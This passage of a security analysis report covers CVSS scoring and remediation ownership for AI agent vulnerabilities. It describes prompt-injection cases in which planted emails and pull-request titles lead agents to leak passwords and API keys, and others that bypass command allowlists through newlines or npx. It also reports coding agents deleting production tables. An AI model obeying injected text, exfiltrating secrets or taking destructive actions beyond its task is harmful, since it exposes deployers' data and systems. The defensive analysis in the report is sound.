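- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]
- Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
- Base score = impact + exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

The score is zero if the impact is zero. A changed scope uses a different impact formula, gives the privileges larger weights and multiplies the result by 1.08 at the end, all of which usually raise the score. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are rated High, and scores of 9.0 or higher are rated Critical.

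FIRST's specification doesn't justify the individual constants, which look arbitrary. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring et al., 2022) reports that the maintainers of CVSS rated a set of real vulnerabilities by hand and then hired mathematicians to fit an equation to the ratings. To check the result, 12 experts from the maintainers' group compared 66 combinations of metric values, which cover 90% of the vulnerabilities in the NVD. The official scores differed by 0.13 points on average, and by at most 0.40, from the closest set of scores that agreed with the experts.

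This is good evidence that the equation reproduces its maintainers' opinion, but the study did not compare scores with losses, so it doesn't show that the score predicts damage. A difference of one or two tenths of a point between two reports means very little.

### How the preconditions change the score

The table varies only the preconditions so that their effect is easy to see. Every case assumes an attack over the network with low complexity, unchanged scope, and high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability. The cases are illustrations, with scores calculated from the formula.

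| What the attack needs | Score | A typical case | Input class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No login and no user action | 9.8 | A visitor submits their own flow to Langflow's public endpoint | Workflow |
| An ordinary login | 8.8 | A Langflow user sends Python code to the code checker | Workflow |
| No login, but a user action | 8.8 | A logged-in Langflow user visits a malicious web page | Configuration, found |
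| An ordinary login and a user action | 8.0 | An employee hides instructions in a shared document, and a colleague asks an agent with a shell about it | Prompt |
| An administrator login | 7.2 | A customer's administrator uploads a package that takes over the provider's server through a flaw in the loader | Module |

The impact in every row is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 5.873. When an attack needs no login or user action, the exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887. The sum is 9.760, which rounds up to 9.8.

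If an attack requires an ordinary login, the weight for privileges falls from 0.85 to 0.62. Exploitability becomes 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.835, and the sum of 8.708 rounds up to 8.8. A required user action has the same effect because its weight is also 0.62.

These figures help in judging a fix. When Langflow's developers began requiring a login for the code checker in 2025, that change alone lowered the severity score by one point.

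In the module row, the score depends on who the attacker is. If the attacker is the administrator, the score is 7.2. If an outsider tricks an administrator into installing the package, the score is 8.8, because the attack needs no privileges but does require user interaction. FIRST gives installation by a system administrator as an example of user interaction.

Analysts can also disagree about the attack vector. A malicious file in a cloned repository travels over the internet, but a coding agent reads it from the developer's disk. If an analyst chooses "local" instead of "network", a score of 8.8 drops to 7.8.

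### What the input class can and cannot tell the scorer

The input class often suggests an attack's preconditions. An attack through a module usually requires user interaction, because somebody has to install the module. Someone who writes a workflow normally has an account. A stranger needs no account to email an agent, and whether a user must act depends on whether the agent reads mail on a schedule or waits for a question.

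These are only tendencies. The Langflow flaw that scores 9.8 is a workflow attack by somebody with no account at all.

An attack's class is a weak predictor of its impact, which depends on what the agent can reach. Suppose an attacker sends three companies the same email, with a hidden instruction to look for passwords and include them in the reply. All three companies' agents follow the instruction, but they have different tools, so the impact can differ.

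| What the agent can do, apart from replying | Impact | Score if the agent reads mail on a schedule | Score if an employee must ask first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read the titles of support tickets | Low for confidentiality | 5.3 | 4.3 |
| Read all customer records | High for confidentiality | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Run shell commands on the server | High for all three | 9.8 | 8.8 |

Every row has the same text and class. Removing the shell and leaving only the ticket titles lowers the score by 4.5 points, and making the agent wait for an employee lowers it by one point.

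If the three companies use the same platform, its vendor should publish one base score for the flaw, based on the reasonable worst case. For a platform that commonly gives agents a shell, this would be the score in the last row. Each company can then calculate an environmental score by replacing metric values in the base score with its own. The company whose agent reads only ticket titles would lower the impact and get 5.3.

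The scorer should count only what the attacker gains. In FIRST's example, an attacker who could already read some data can now also change it, so only the loss of integrity counts. Similarly, an attacker who already administers the machine gains nothing from the n8n node that runs commands on the host, so the impact and the score are both zero. The impact is high if the attacker is an ordinary employee on a shared server.

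### Where CVSS fits agents badly

#### Attacks that work only some of the time

Attack complexity is either low or high, and it is low if the attacker "can expect repeatable success". A prompt attack that works in 40% of runs doesn't fit either value well. On a strict reading its complexity is high, which lowers a score of 9.8 to 8.1 and the severity rating from Critical to High.

A better rule is to base the score on the consequences of a failed attempt. If an attacker can send a hundred emails and nobody notices the 99 that fail, success is repeatable in practice and "low" is fairer. If a failure alerts the victim or uses up the only opportunity, "high" is more accurate. The report should give the measured success rate next to the score, because this rule can give the same score to an attack that succeeds in 1% of runs and one that succeeds in 90%.

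The choice of model also affects the success rate. Santra, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *ACaM*, built ten working attacks on open-source agents. With a small model that had little safety training, nine worked on the first attempt. Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked the blunt versions, but all ten worked once the researchers framed the prompts more subtly. FIRST tells analysts to score a product in whatever configuration the attack needs, so a vendor should not lower the base score because some customers use a more resistant model. Those customers can account for the model in their own environmental scores, though the Haiku results suggest they should be cautious about doing so.

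#### Approvals that people give by habit

If an attack needs somebody to click "approve", it counts as requiring user interaction, and the score falls from 9.8 to 8.8. The reduction is the same whether the reviewer reads every command or approves out of habit after dozens of requests.

CVSS partly remedies this through its environmental metrics, which can raise a score as well as lower it. A deployer who finds that users have stored an "allow always" approval covering the command can change the user interaction metric to "none", which restores the 9.8. CVSS has no similar setting for users who still see each request but have stopped reading it. The analyst can only describe this in words, preferably with the share of requests that users reject.

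#### Chains

A single score for a chain of flaws doesn't show which ones would remain after a repair. The Langflow attack that starts from a malicious web page scores 8.8 as a whole because it needs a user action. The flaw in the code checker at the end of the chain also scores 8.8 on its own because it needs an ordinary login. Fixing only the earlier flaws would therefore leave one with the same score as the full chain.

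Each finding in a chain should therefore have its own score, and so should the chain as a whole. The scorer should base the chain's score on the preconditions the attacker faces at the start and the harm at the end, so a login that the attacker steals along the way does not count as a precondition.

#### Malicious modules

CVSS rates flaws in products, so it is of little use for scoring malicious skills. Nearly every malicious skill on an agent with shell access would score 8.8, regardless of how many people had installed it.

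CVSS does not cover the number of affected customers or the money lost, which are the facts that matter most for a malicious module. A report should state how many people installed the module, which credentials it could read and whether anyone can still download it. A weakness in the loader or the registry can have its own CVSS score.

#### Unsafe settings

Suppose a platform gives strangers full control if the deployer leaves automatic login on and opens the server to the internet. Under FIRST's rule about configurations, the base score is 9.8 even if only one deployer in a thousand has done this. The score is useful to that deployer but may mislead the others. Deployers should check whether they use this configuration before looking at the score, because if they don't, the urgency is low regardless of the score.

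### CVSS 4.0 and the two scores for one Langflow flaw

GCVE's *Langflow has Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Public Flow Build Endpoint* (2026) lists two Critical scores for CVE-2026-33017. The NVD gave it 9.8 under CVSS 3.1, and GitHub gave it 9.3 under CVSS 4.0.

GitHub's score is lower because the two versions of the scoring system calculate scores differently, not because GitHub considered the flaw less serious. Both records describe a low-complexity attack over the network that needs no login or user action and fully compromises the Langflow server. GitHub's record also includes some harm to other systems, which the NVD's leaves out. A team that sorts its work by score should not mix the two versions in one list.

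Version 4.0 made several changes that affect reports about agents:

- It replaced scope with separate impact ratings for the vulnerable system and for any "subsequent" systems. For an agent, the subsequent systems might be the mailbox, the code repository and the customer database that it can reach with stored credentials.
- It divided user interaction into none, passive and active, as Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* lists them. Broadly, passive interaction is ordinary use, while active interaction is a deliberate step such as approving a command.
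- It added a metric for attack requirements, which covers conditions in the target's deployment that the attack depends on.

The division of user interaction would help analysts score EchoLeak, which required only that an employee ask Copilot a routine question. Under version 3.1, an analyst must choose between "none", which matches the popular label "zero-click", and "required", which matches FIRST's definition. "Passive" describes the case better than either. None of the three changes lets the analyst record a success rate.

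Version 4.0 also has metrics for threats, such as whether working attack code exists. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the calculation assumes the most severe value for any left empty. GitHub left them empty for CVE-2026-33017, so its score of 9.3 already assumes active attacks, and news of an attack would not raise it. Supplemental metrics, such as whether attackers can automate the attack, never change the score.

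Other entries in the same record are more useful than either score for deciding what to fix this week, because many flaws with a base score of 9.8 are never exploited. CISA confirmed exploitation of this one and noted that attackers could automate the attack and gain total control. In June, the record's entry from another tracking service listed a value of 0.98 from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the probability that attackers will use a flaw within the next 30 days.

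### Attack trees combined with CVSS

In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) propose a way to score a whole attack path instead of a single flaw. They apply it to the design of a medical assistant that can read patient records. For each attacker goal, such as changing a treatment recommendation, they draw a tree whose branches are the ways to achieve it. Each branch consists of preconditions followed by the attack itself.

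The analyst finds a published vulnerability that resembles each step and borrows its exploitability from CVSS. Three rules combine the steps:

1. If any one of several steps is enough, take the highest exploitability, because the attacker will choose the easiest.
2. If the attacker needs all of them, take the lowest, because the hardest step limits the attack.
3. If preconditions must come before the attack, take the lower of the two stages. The attack step counts as high complexity unless most of the preconditions are low complexity.

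The impact enters only once, at the end of the path. This prevents the analyst from counting the same damage at several steps.

In the prompt injection path, the attacker can control what reaches the model in five ways. The easiest is to take over a user's computer, with an exploitability of 3.89, and the hardest is to use a stolen key, with 2.07. Delivering the malicious prompt also has an exploitability of 3.89, so the whole path does too. Changing a treatment recommendation has a high impact, but only on integrity, which adds 3.60 and brings the severity score to 7.5 after rounding up.

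The method is most informative when it compares defences. The scores in the last column follow from the same formula.

| Defence | Exploitability of the path | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.89 | 7.5 |
| Filters and separated input channels for the prompt | 2.22 | 5.9 |
| Protection for all five ways in | 1.62 | 5.3 |
| Protection for all five ways in, with prompt filters and human approval | 1.62 | 5.3 |

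Human approval does not change the result in the last row, because the other defences already make entry the harder stage. Nagaraja and Bahsi also give approval the highest of their four cost levels, but they still see a use for it as a last safeguard before a dangerous medical action.

Nagaraja and Bahsi's approach has some weaknesses for triage. Many of the paths score 7.5, because most need only network access and each has a high impact on one property. They acknowledge this and warn against treating such paths as equivalent. Taking the lowest value also ignores the length of a path, so five difficult steps in a row score the same as one. They also assume the benefit of each defence. They treat prompt filters as enough to raise the complexity from low to high, although persistent attackers have often got past such filters.

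An analyst applying the method to an agent that reads email should also change the tree. An attacker can email a support mailbox without taking over a computer or stealing a key, so hardening those five routes would not lower the score of an attack sent that way.

### Agent-specific and vendor ratings

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) builds on CVSS and adds factors for the agent itself, such as how independently it acts and which tools it can use. These factors fill a gap, since CVSS has no metric for autonomy, but they can count the same thing twice. If an agent's shell access has already raised the impact to its maximum, raising the score again for powerful tools doesn't describe any additional harm. Reports of an AIVSS score should include the CVSS score it started from and the AIVSS version.

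Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each rate and reward reports about their products under their own rules. A company's reward reflects what it wants researchers to look for and which problems it accepts responsibility for. A report outside those rules may earn nothing even if a deployer could lose data. An analyst should therefore copy the rating exactly and not convert it into a CVSS score. The analyst should also record the programme's name and the date, because the companies revise their rules.

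### Does the input class predict severity?

Some classes of attack are plausibly worse than others, and figures from Santra and colleagues seem to support this. Their program, ACaM, reads an agent's source code to work out what each tool can do, regardless of its description. It then looks for paths from untrusted input to a dangerous operation, or from a secret to an outside destination. It found 1,920 such paths in 43 public agents.

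| Family | Paths | Typical severity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code execution | 107 | Critical |
| Exposed secrets and credentials | 16 | Critical |
| Indirect prompt injection | 1,692 | High |
| Database injection | 64 | High |
| Missing access control | 15 | High |
| Requests to internal or outside addresses | 6 | High |
| Malicious page content | 4 | High |
| Other | 16 | Medium |

The severity of each family doesn't show that prompt attacks are less severe than attacks that run code, because the families are not input classes. They mix how an attack gets in ("indirect prompt injection") with what it achieves ("code execution"). A prompt attack that runs code therefore goes into the code execution family and raises that family's severity instead of the severity of indirect prompt injection.

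Two of the ten working attacks show that prompt attacks can differ in severity depending on what the planted text can reach. In one agent, an attacker planted text in a search result, and the agent passed code to a Python interpreter that had no sandbox, which Santra and colleagues rate Critical. In another, the planted text caused a web address chosen by the attacker to remain in the agent's audit records, which they rate High.

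The ratings need some care because a language model assigned them while deciding whether each path was real, and some paths are rated lower than their family. The researchers reviewed all 123 paths in the two Critical families and confirmed that they exist in the code. For the rest, they relied on the model, which accepted more than 98% of the candidates it assessed.

The ratings also differ from CVSS ratings. Two of the attacks rated Critical require the attacker to replace a data file on the machine where the agent runs, and the attacker's code then runs at startup. If the attacker has an ordinary account on that machine, this is a local attack requiring low privileges, and its CVSS score with unchanged scope is 7.8 (High). Santra and colleagues appear to have given more weight to an attack's result than to the access it requires.

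ACaM therefore does not show that the input class predicts severity. To test this, researchers would need reports that give both an input class and a full set of CVSS metrics, and would have to compare attacks on agents with the same tools and credentials. Otherwise, a class could look dangerous only because people tested it on powerful agents. Actual losses would measure severity better than CVSS scores, because the CVSS impact metrics already include what the attacker could reach and would therefore favour the agent's access as the explanation for severity.

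## Deciding who must remediate

An analyst can use an attack's input class to make a first guess about who should fix the vulnerability, but the guess is often wrong. The hostile issue comment was a prompt attack, yet the maintainers who wrote the workflow were best placed to stop it. The analyst therefore needs to decide who is responsible for each finding separately.

### Four questions about responsibility

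Like the rules for classification, this procedure is a proposal and not a standard.

1. Who can remove the weakness? This is whoever can change the component with the missing or faulty check, so that the attack fails even if nobody else does anything. That party is the remediation owner. If several parties qualify, choose the one whose change would protect the most installations and list the others as alternatives.
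2. Who can only reduce exposure? A deployer who takes a vulnerable server off the internet makes the attack harder but leaves the server vulnerable. Record such measures as temporary.
3. Who knew about the risk, and since when? Note when each party received a report or warning and what it asked them to do. Under the test for insecure defaults, a specific warning can make a deployer responsible for an exposure. It can't make the deployer able to repair the vendor's code.
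4. Who must act first while the fix is pending? This is whoever can soonest keep the attack from reaching its sink, even if they did nothing wrong. Give them a specific action and a date.

Only Langflow's developers could stop the server from building a visitor's flow, so they were responsible for fixing the vulnerability in public flows. Deployers then had to install the fix quickly, because CISA confirmed attacks five days after the vulnerability's record appeared. Microsoft was responsible for fixing EchoLeak and also had to act first, because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers and apparently no administrator's setting would have helped.

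If the owner refuses to fix the weakness or has abandoned the software, the deployer has to remove the component, contain it or accept the risk in writing. The report should still name the party who could have fixed the weakness, or a later reader may conclude that the deployer caused it.

### The usual answer for each class

| Input class | Platform vendor | Module author | Deployer | End user | Where the usual answer fails |
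| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt | Owner: check tool calls outside the model | Limit what the module's tools accept | Remove tools and credentials the task doesn't need | Refuse approvals for actions they didn't request | The deployer's own workflow gives strangers access to a powerful agent, so the deployer owns the fix |
| Module, malicious | Owner of the listing, if the vendor runs the registry: withdraw it | None, if the author is the attacker | Owner of installed copies: delete them and replace credentials | Stop using it and report where it came from | The loader gives every module too much authority, which the vendor must change |
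| Module, vulnerable | Warn users or block the affected version | Owner: publish a corrected version | Install the correction or disable the module | Stop using it until then | The author has disappeared, so the deployer must replace the module |
| Workflow | Owner: reject definitions from people without permission, and isolate the code | Usually none | Update the platform and restrict who may edit | Read a shared file before importing it | Someone with permission imported a tampered file, so the deployer must remove it |
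| Configuration, supplied | Owner: ask before applying settings from outside | Usually none | Delete the setting and find out how it got there | Avoid opening unfamiliar projects | The attacker used a stolen administrator account, so the deployer must secure it |
| Configuration, found | Ship a safer default | Usually none | Owner: correct the setting | Usually none | The default was insecure or no safer setting existed, so the vendor owns the fix |

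Attacks whose class is "none", such as the false display name in OpenClaw, usually belong to the vendor because they exploit ordinary software flaws.

The type of input is least reliable for deciding who must remediate when the attack uses prompts. A vendor can build a check on tool calls, but the check has to reflect what a particular task allows, and often only the application's developer or the deployer knows that.

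Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, demonstrated this with email agents. Their hostile message was disguised as a technical notice, such as a warning that the mailbox was full, and presented the attacker's aim as the fix. It succeeded in 353 of 480 controlled trials (73.54%), while older attack templates succeeded in 4.58% to 8.13%. Protective wording and markers around the email barely helped. Progent, the policy checker described earlier, lowered the success rate to 26.67%.

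The researchers then built a check that queries the mail provider to verify the claim. If the mailbox really is full, the check also tests whether the proposed action and recipient make sense for the user's task, since a full mailbox is no reason to send its contents to a stranger. The check stopped all 480 attacks. The same team designed the attack and the defence, so the result is weak evidence about emails with a different pretext. But it shows that a developer who knows how email works can add a check that a general-purpose filter lacks. Neither the end user nor the model's developer can add it.

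### What happened to the reports

Wu and colleagues reported their findings to four vendors of frameworks for building agents and 63 vendors of email applications. Their attack had worked on all 63 applications, after fewer than two attempts on average. All four framework vendors acknowledged the risk, but only 18 of the application vendors (29%) did. Maintainers of GitHub workflows responded at a similar rate, replying to 26 of 85 full reports (31%).

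The reports led to 16 CVE identifiers, but the flaws were still unfixed when the study appeared. The researchers withheld the identifiers and the vendors' names to avoid directing attackers to vulnerable products. This precaution was reasonable, but it left deployers unable to find out whether their own product was affected. They could only reduce exposure, for example by preventing the agent from writing to new recipients. A CVE identifier is evidence that somebody has recognised a flaw, but the analyst has to check separately whether a corrected version exists.

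Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Takedown*, studied eight coding agents. Without any approval from the user, they ran arbitrary commands through five of them and stole data from anywhere on the user's machine through four. Of the 15 issues they list as reported to vendors, two received CVE identifiers and fixes. The paper's text counts two more as duplicates of earlier reports, but its table marks three as duplicates and lists the other ten only as "reported".

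The list leaves out issues that vendors called intended behaviour and declined to fix, and Lee and colleagues do not say how many there were. Fewer than two in 15 of all their reports therefore led to a CVE.

Both issues with CVEs were errors in how an agent parsed commands. One agent did not account for the fact that a line break can start a second command, so an attacker could add a forbidden command after a permitted one. Another company's agent had the same kind of error, but the report of it had not led to a CVE. The difference may only reflect how quickly the two companies worked, but it is still a reason not to treat the absence of a CVE as evidence that a product is safe.

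The vendors rejected reports mainly on the grounds that the user starts the attack by asking the agent to do something that exposes it to hostile text. Lee and colleagues reply that these actions are ordinary, such as searching the web or cloning a repository, and that the consequences are severe.

The vendors' argument is stronger for repositories than for web searches. Opening an untrusted project was already risky in conventional code editors, which can run commands from a project's settings. Someone who asks an agent to search the web hasn't chosen or seen the pages it will read, so they can hardly consent to any instructions on them.

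### Hijacked review agents: bounties without CVEs

In April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan, working with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, published attacks on three agents that work inside GitHub's automated jobs. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* lists the agents as Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. Guan called the method "Comment and Control", which is also the title of the large study of GitHub workflows discussed earlier.

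Anthropic's agent reviews proposed code changes for security problems. According to OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*, a malicious instruction in the title of a proposed change made the agent post its own API key as a comment. Google's agent published its key in a similar way. The attacker needed no server to receive the stolen key because GitHub displayed it.

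In Guan's account, which ThreatCluster reposted, GitHub had gone further than the other two companies by removing secrets from the agent's environment, scanning output for secrets and restricting network connections, but Guan got past all three protections. A deployer who relied on them was using the product as designed, so GitHub, not the deployer, is responsible for the failure.

The companies' response is less well documented. Guan reports that Google's bounty was $1,337. Claw Times, a weak source that cites The Register, reports that all three companies paid bounties but that none issued a CVE or a public security advisory.

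A bounty doesn't tell customers which versions are affected. A company might argue that customers don't need a CVE for a service that runs entirely on the vendor's servers, because they have nothing to install, though Microsoft published one for EchoLeak. The argument is weaker for GitHub actions, because a workflow file can specify an old version of an action and keep using it after the developers fix the current one.

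Deployers also have some control over this attack. OODA Loop notes that GitHub by default withholds secrets from some jobs started by pull requests from forks. Whether it does so depends on the trigger event the maintainers chose. An analyst should therefore open a finding for the agent's vendor, and a second for the maintainers if their workflow gives secrets to a job that outsiders can start. The maintainers should act first by replacing any key the agent could have read and limiting who can start the job. They should not wait for a CVE, since there may never be one.

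### MCP: who is responsible for a command in a settings entry?

A platform starts a local MCP server by running the command in the server's settings entry, then exchanges messages with it through the server's standard input and output (STDIO). Anthropic's official software development kits (SDKs) for MCP include this launch mechanism, and many applications are built on them.

OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* calls this a critical flaw in the protocol itself. OX's researchers found applications that let an outsider write or influence the entry, for example through a web page with no login, and ran commands on six live platforms. They asked Anthropic to change the design. They report that Anthropic declined because the behaviour was "expected", and that it called the launch mechanism a secure default and held developers responsible for checking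 what users put into it.

According to AI Blogpost, a secondary source, Anthropic's further reason was that filtering the commands would either break the connection method or move the vulnerability to another layer. The security company ARMO also defended the design. According to Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE*, ARMO compared launching an MCP server to installing an npm package, which can also run code on the user's machine.

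ARMO's comparison works when a deployer chooses the server, but not when a visitor to a web application writes the entry, because the visitor is then choosing a program for somebody else's machine. The SDK receives only the command, so the application's developer is the one who knows whether the entry came from an administrator or a stranger.

OX's own list of affected products supports putting the first duty on application developers. Developers had patched three of the ten entries (LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT) without needing a change to the protocol. Six others were listed only as "reported", and one as "warning". The list gives two different products the same CVE number, so it should be checked before it is used to identify products.

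The other side of the argument is that so many developers made the same mistake. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, an opinion piece critical of Anthropic, lists the four changes that OX proposed:

- start only programs declared in a manifest, instead of any command in the entry
- block high-risk programs by default
- require developers to switch on a clearly labelled dangerous mode before they can use changeable arguments
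- make marketplaces verify the identity of whoever signs a server's security manifest

These would probably prevent some future mistakes, but a change to the SDKs would protect downstream users only once applications adopted the new version, not instantly, as OX Security says. A list of permitted programs can also fail. In Upsonic, one of OX's ten cases, an attacker got around such a list through the arguments of `npx` and `npm`, two permitted programs that can download and run others.

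OX sells a product that detects this pattern, so it has a commercial interest in the dispute. Its headline download count does not measure installations, and its figure of 200,000 vulnerable instances is an upper estimate.

An analyst can assign a report without settling the dispute. If an application lets an untrusted person write a tool-server entry, the application's developer is responsible for fixing that vulnerability. The lack of protection in the SDK is a separate finding for MCP's maintainers, with the status "disputed". According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic donated MCP to a foundation within the Linux Foundation in December 2025, so Anthropic may no longer be the only maintainer. Until the application is fixed, the deployer should stop users from adding servers and keep the application off the open internet.

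### How vendors decide what is in scope

Vendors use different rules to reject reports that can look alike. The right-hand column lists the additional evidence that would turn each rejected report into a vulnerability report.

| What the vendor excluded | What the reporter would need to show |
| --- | --- |
| OpenClaw: a successful prompt injection and nothing more | The attack bypassed a policy, a login or a sandbox |
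| Langflow, before it restricted custom components: code execution by a logged-in user | On a current default installation, someone other than a superuser can run the code |
| Coding-agent vendors in *Takedown*: attacks that the user's own request sets off | The agent ran a command that its own rules should have blocked |
| Anthropic, on MCP: running the command in a settings entry | A particular application lets an untrusted person write the entry |

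OpenClaw's condition comes directly from its trust model. The conditions in the last two rows are inferred from the reports that received CVEs. In each case, the reporter identified a control that the developers claimed the product had, or an access rule it should have enforced, and showed that it failed.

Before sending a report, the analyst should try the injected action without the model, as in the test for a missing permission check. An analyst can sometimes describe the same incident either as "the model obeyed a hostile email," which OpenClaw may reject under its rule, or as "the agent wrote outside its sandbox after reading a hostile email," which describes a broken boundary.

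A rejection determines what the vendor will do and possibly what it will pay, but it doesn't change the risk to the deployer's data. The analyst should save the vendor's answer with the date and the policy version.

### What "shared responsibility" means in practice

The Frontier Model Forum divides responsibility for agent security among developers of agents and their models, deployers, providers of tools and of the software around the model, outside services that agents contact, and users. It argues that guidance for each group should match the parts that group controls, which is consistent with the first question of the procedure.

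It divides the work unevenly, though. It gives deployers a list of specific measures: sandboxing, minimal permissions, monitoring, checks on inputs and outputs, and logs that can support an investigation. Model developers are to keep working on defences against prompt injection and poisoned memory. It defines tool providers but assigns them no task, although a module's author is often the only person who can fix it if it is vulnerable. The Forum's members develop AI models, so they have an interest in how much of the work falls to others.

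Eykholt and colleagues, the IBM researchers who tested two agent products, are more sceptical about passing security work to others. They observe that developers often leave security to the model, through vague instructions, or to end users who cannot fully assess the risk. They also question how much deployers can manage. OpenClaw's permissions apply at several levels, with complicated precedence rules, so a deployer can easily write a policy that doesn't do what they intended. An automated audit may miss the error because the policy is valid.

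They propose ready-made protections, such as a hardened sandbox that a developer can add with a simple call. One competent team would then do work that thousands of deployers now do separately and often badly. This is a good reason to prefer assigning the fix to the vendor when either the vendor or the deployer could make it.

Experts also favour asking less of users. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. On a scale from 1 to 5, the median rating of responsibility was 4 or 5 for developers of general-purpose AI across nearly all of 24 risks, and for governments, regulators and standards bodies across most of them. Users and people affected by AI received at most a moderate rating, although the experts considered them the most vulnerable.

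The survey by Saeri and colleagues covered risks from AI in general, including false information and environmental harm, not flaws in agent platforms. They also defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, ability and causal influence, so a high rating doesn't show that a party can fix a given problem. For example, the developer of a general-purpose model cannot repair Langflow's server. The survey is better evidence about who should be responsible for AI risks in general than about who should receive a report of a particular flaw.

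### Exposures that no patch removes

Some findings have no vendor to report them to. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes a team on which three developers had turned off approvals for their coding agents, on machines that also held credentials for production databases. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents deleted tables from production systems. The developers had created these as temporary tables and meant to rebuild them, so nobody lost any data and the company did not treat the deletions as incidents.

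Every component had worked as designed, but nothing would have stopped the agents from deleting an important table instead. If the security team had only reviewed and closed the alerts about the two deletions, the same combination of settings and credentials would have remained.

Salomon and colleagues propose that security teams record such a combination as an "agentic posture vulnerability". It must meet four conditions:

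- It lasts beyond a single event.
- It applies to tasks that people routinely give the agent.
- The agent can cause a serious effect.
- That effect goes beyond what the task authorises, lacks a required check, or leaves too little evidence for anyone to govern the agent's authority.

The record names an owner and stays open until somebody reduces the agent's authority, adds the missing check or formally accepts the risk. In the example, the remedy was to make database access read-only by default and require temporary extra rights and a separate approval for changes to production tables. To close the record, the team would have to test every affected machine and confirm that the database refuses such a change or requires approval.

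This is a practical way to handle reports that a vendor has closed as intended behaviour. It gives the deployer a task with an owner and a test, so the issue isn't forgotten after the vendor rejects it. It also suits prompt attacks that a filter has mitigated but not fixed.

Salomon and colleagues work for Bluebear Security, which develops security technology for coding agents and could benefit if companies adopt the idea. Their paper does not evaluate any product. They acknowledge that one confidential case can't show how common such exposures are, and that nobody has tested whether the records lead to faster repairs. They also acknowledge that distinguishing these exposures from ordinary lapses in control is partly a matter of judgement.

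A vendor could also misuse the idea by describing its own defect as the customer's "posture". Salomon and colleagues reject this, arguing that a product defect should still get a CVE and a patch. They cite CVE-2025-55284, in which Claude Code's default list of permitted commands was too broad and allowed files to leak. Anthropic corrected it in version 1.0.4. A deployer's record should therefore supplement, not replace, the report to the vendor.

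### Legal duties in the European Union

Two EU laws limit how freely vendors can decide these questions for products sold in Europe.

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers software as well as devices. Its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, and most of its other duties apply from 11 December 2027. The reporting duties also cover products that were already on the market.

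Under Article 14, a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must notify the designated national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The deadlines run as follows:

| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe security incident affecting the product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of learning of it | Within 24 hours of learning of it |
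| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of learning of it | Within 72 hours of learning of it |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available | Within one month of the fuller notification |

The manufacturer must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves. This matters most to deployers who have to act before a patch exists.

The duty to report depends on reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw. A researcher's demonstration doesn't trigger it, so the demonstrations in *Takedown* and the email study would not by themselves have required reports. An analyst who finds evidence of a real attack should send it to the vendor at once and note the time, because the vendor's 24 hours to report start when it becomes aware of the attack.

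From December 2027, manufacturers must also supply products with a secure default configuration, unless a business customer agrees otherwise for a tailor-made product. They must handle vulnerabilities throughout a stated support period, and if they find a flaw in a component, including an open-source one, they must report it to its maintainer. A vendor that ships an unsafe setting will then find it harder to argue that the deployer should have changed it.

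The Act covers free and open-source software only if someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a skill without making money from it is normally outside the Act, while a company that sells an open-source agent platform is a manufacturer. An intermediate category, "open-source software stewards", includes foundations that give sustained support to software intended for commercial use. Stewards must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with authorities and, to the extent that they take part in development, report exploited vulnerabilities. The article that sets out these duties applies from December 2027, and stewards do not face administrative fines under the Act.

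The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, concerns compensation. EU countries must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. It expressly treats software as a product. An injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was negligent.

A manufacturer can be liable if a product was unsafe because the manufacturer failed to provide a security update that was within its control. Its liability to the victim can be reduced if the victim was also at fault, but not because an attacker exploited the defect.

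The directive covers only some agent attacks. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. Property and data used only for professional purposes don't count. If a defect causes a personal agent to delete someone's family photographs, the owner may have a claim. A company whose customer list leaks would need another legal basis, such as its contract with the vendor.

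Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt here too. But a manufacturer that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for a defect in the software, even though the volunteer who wrote it is not.

Deployers have duties of their own when an attack exposes personal data. Under Article 33 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the organisation that controls the data must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. This deadline applies even if the vendor is responsible for the fix and has not replied.
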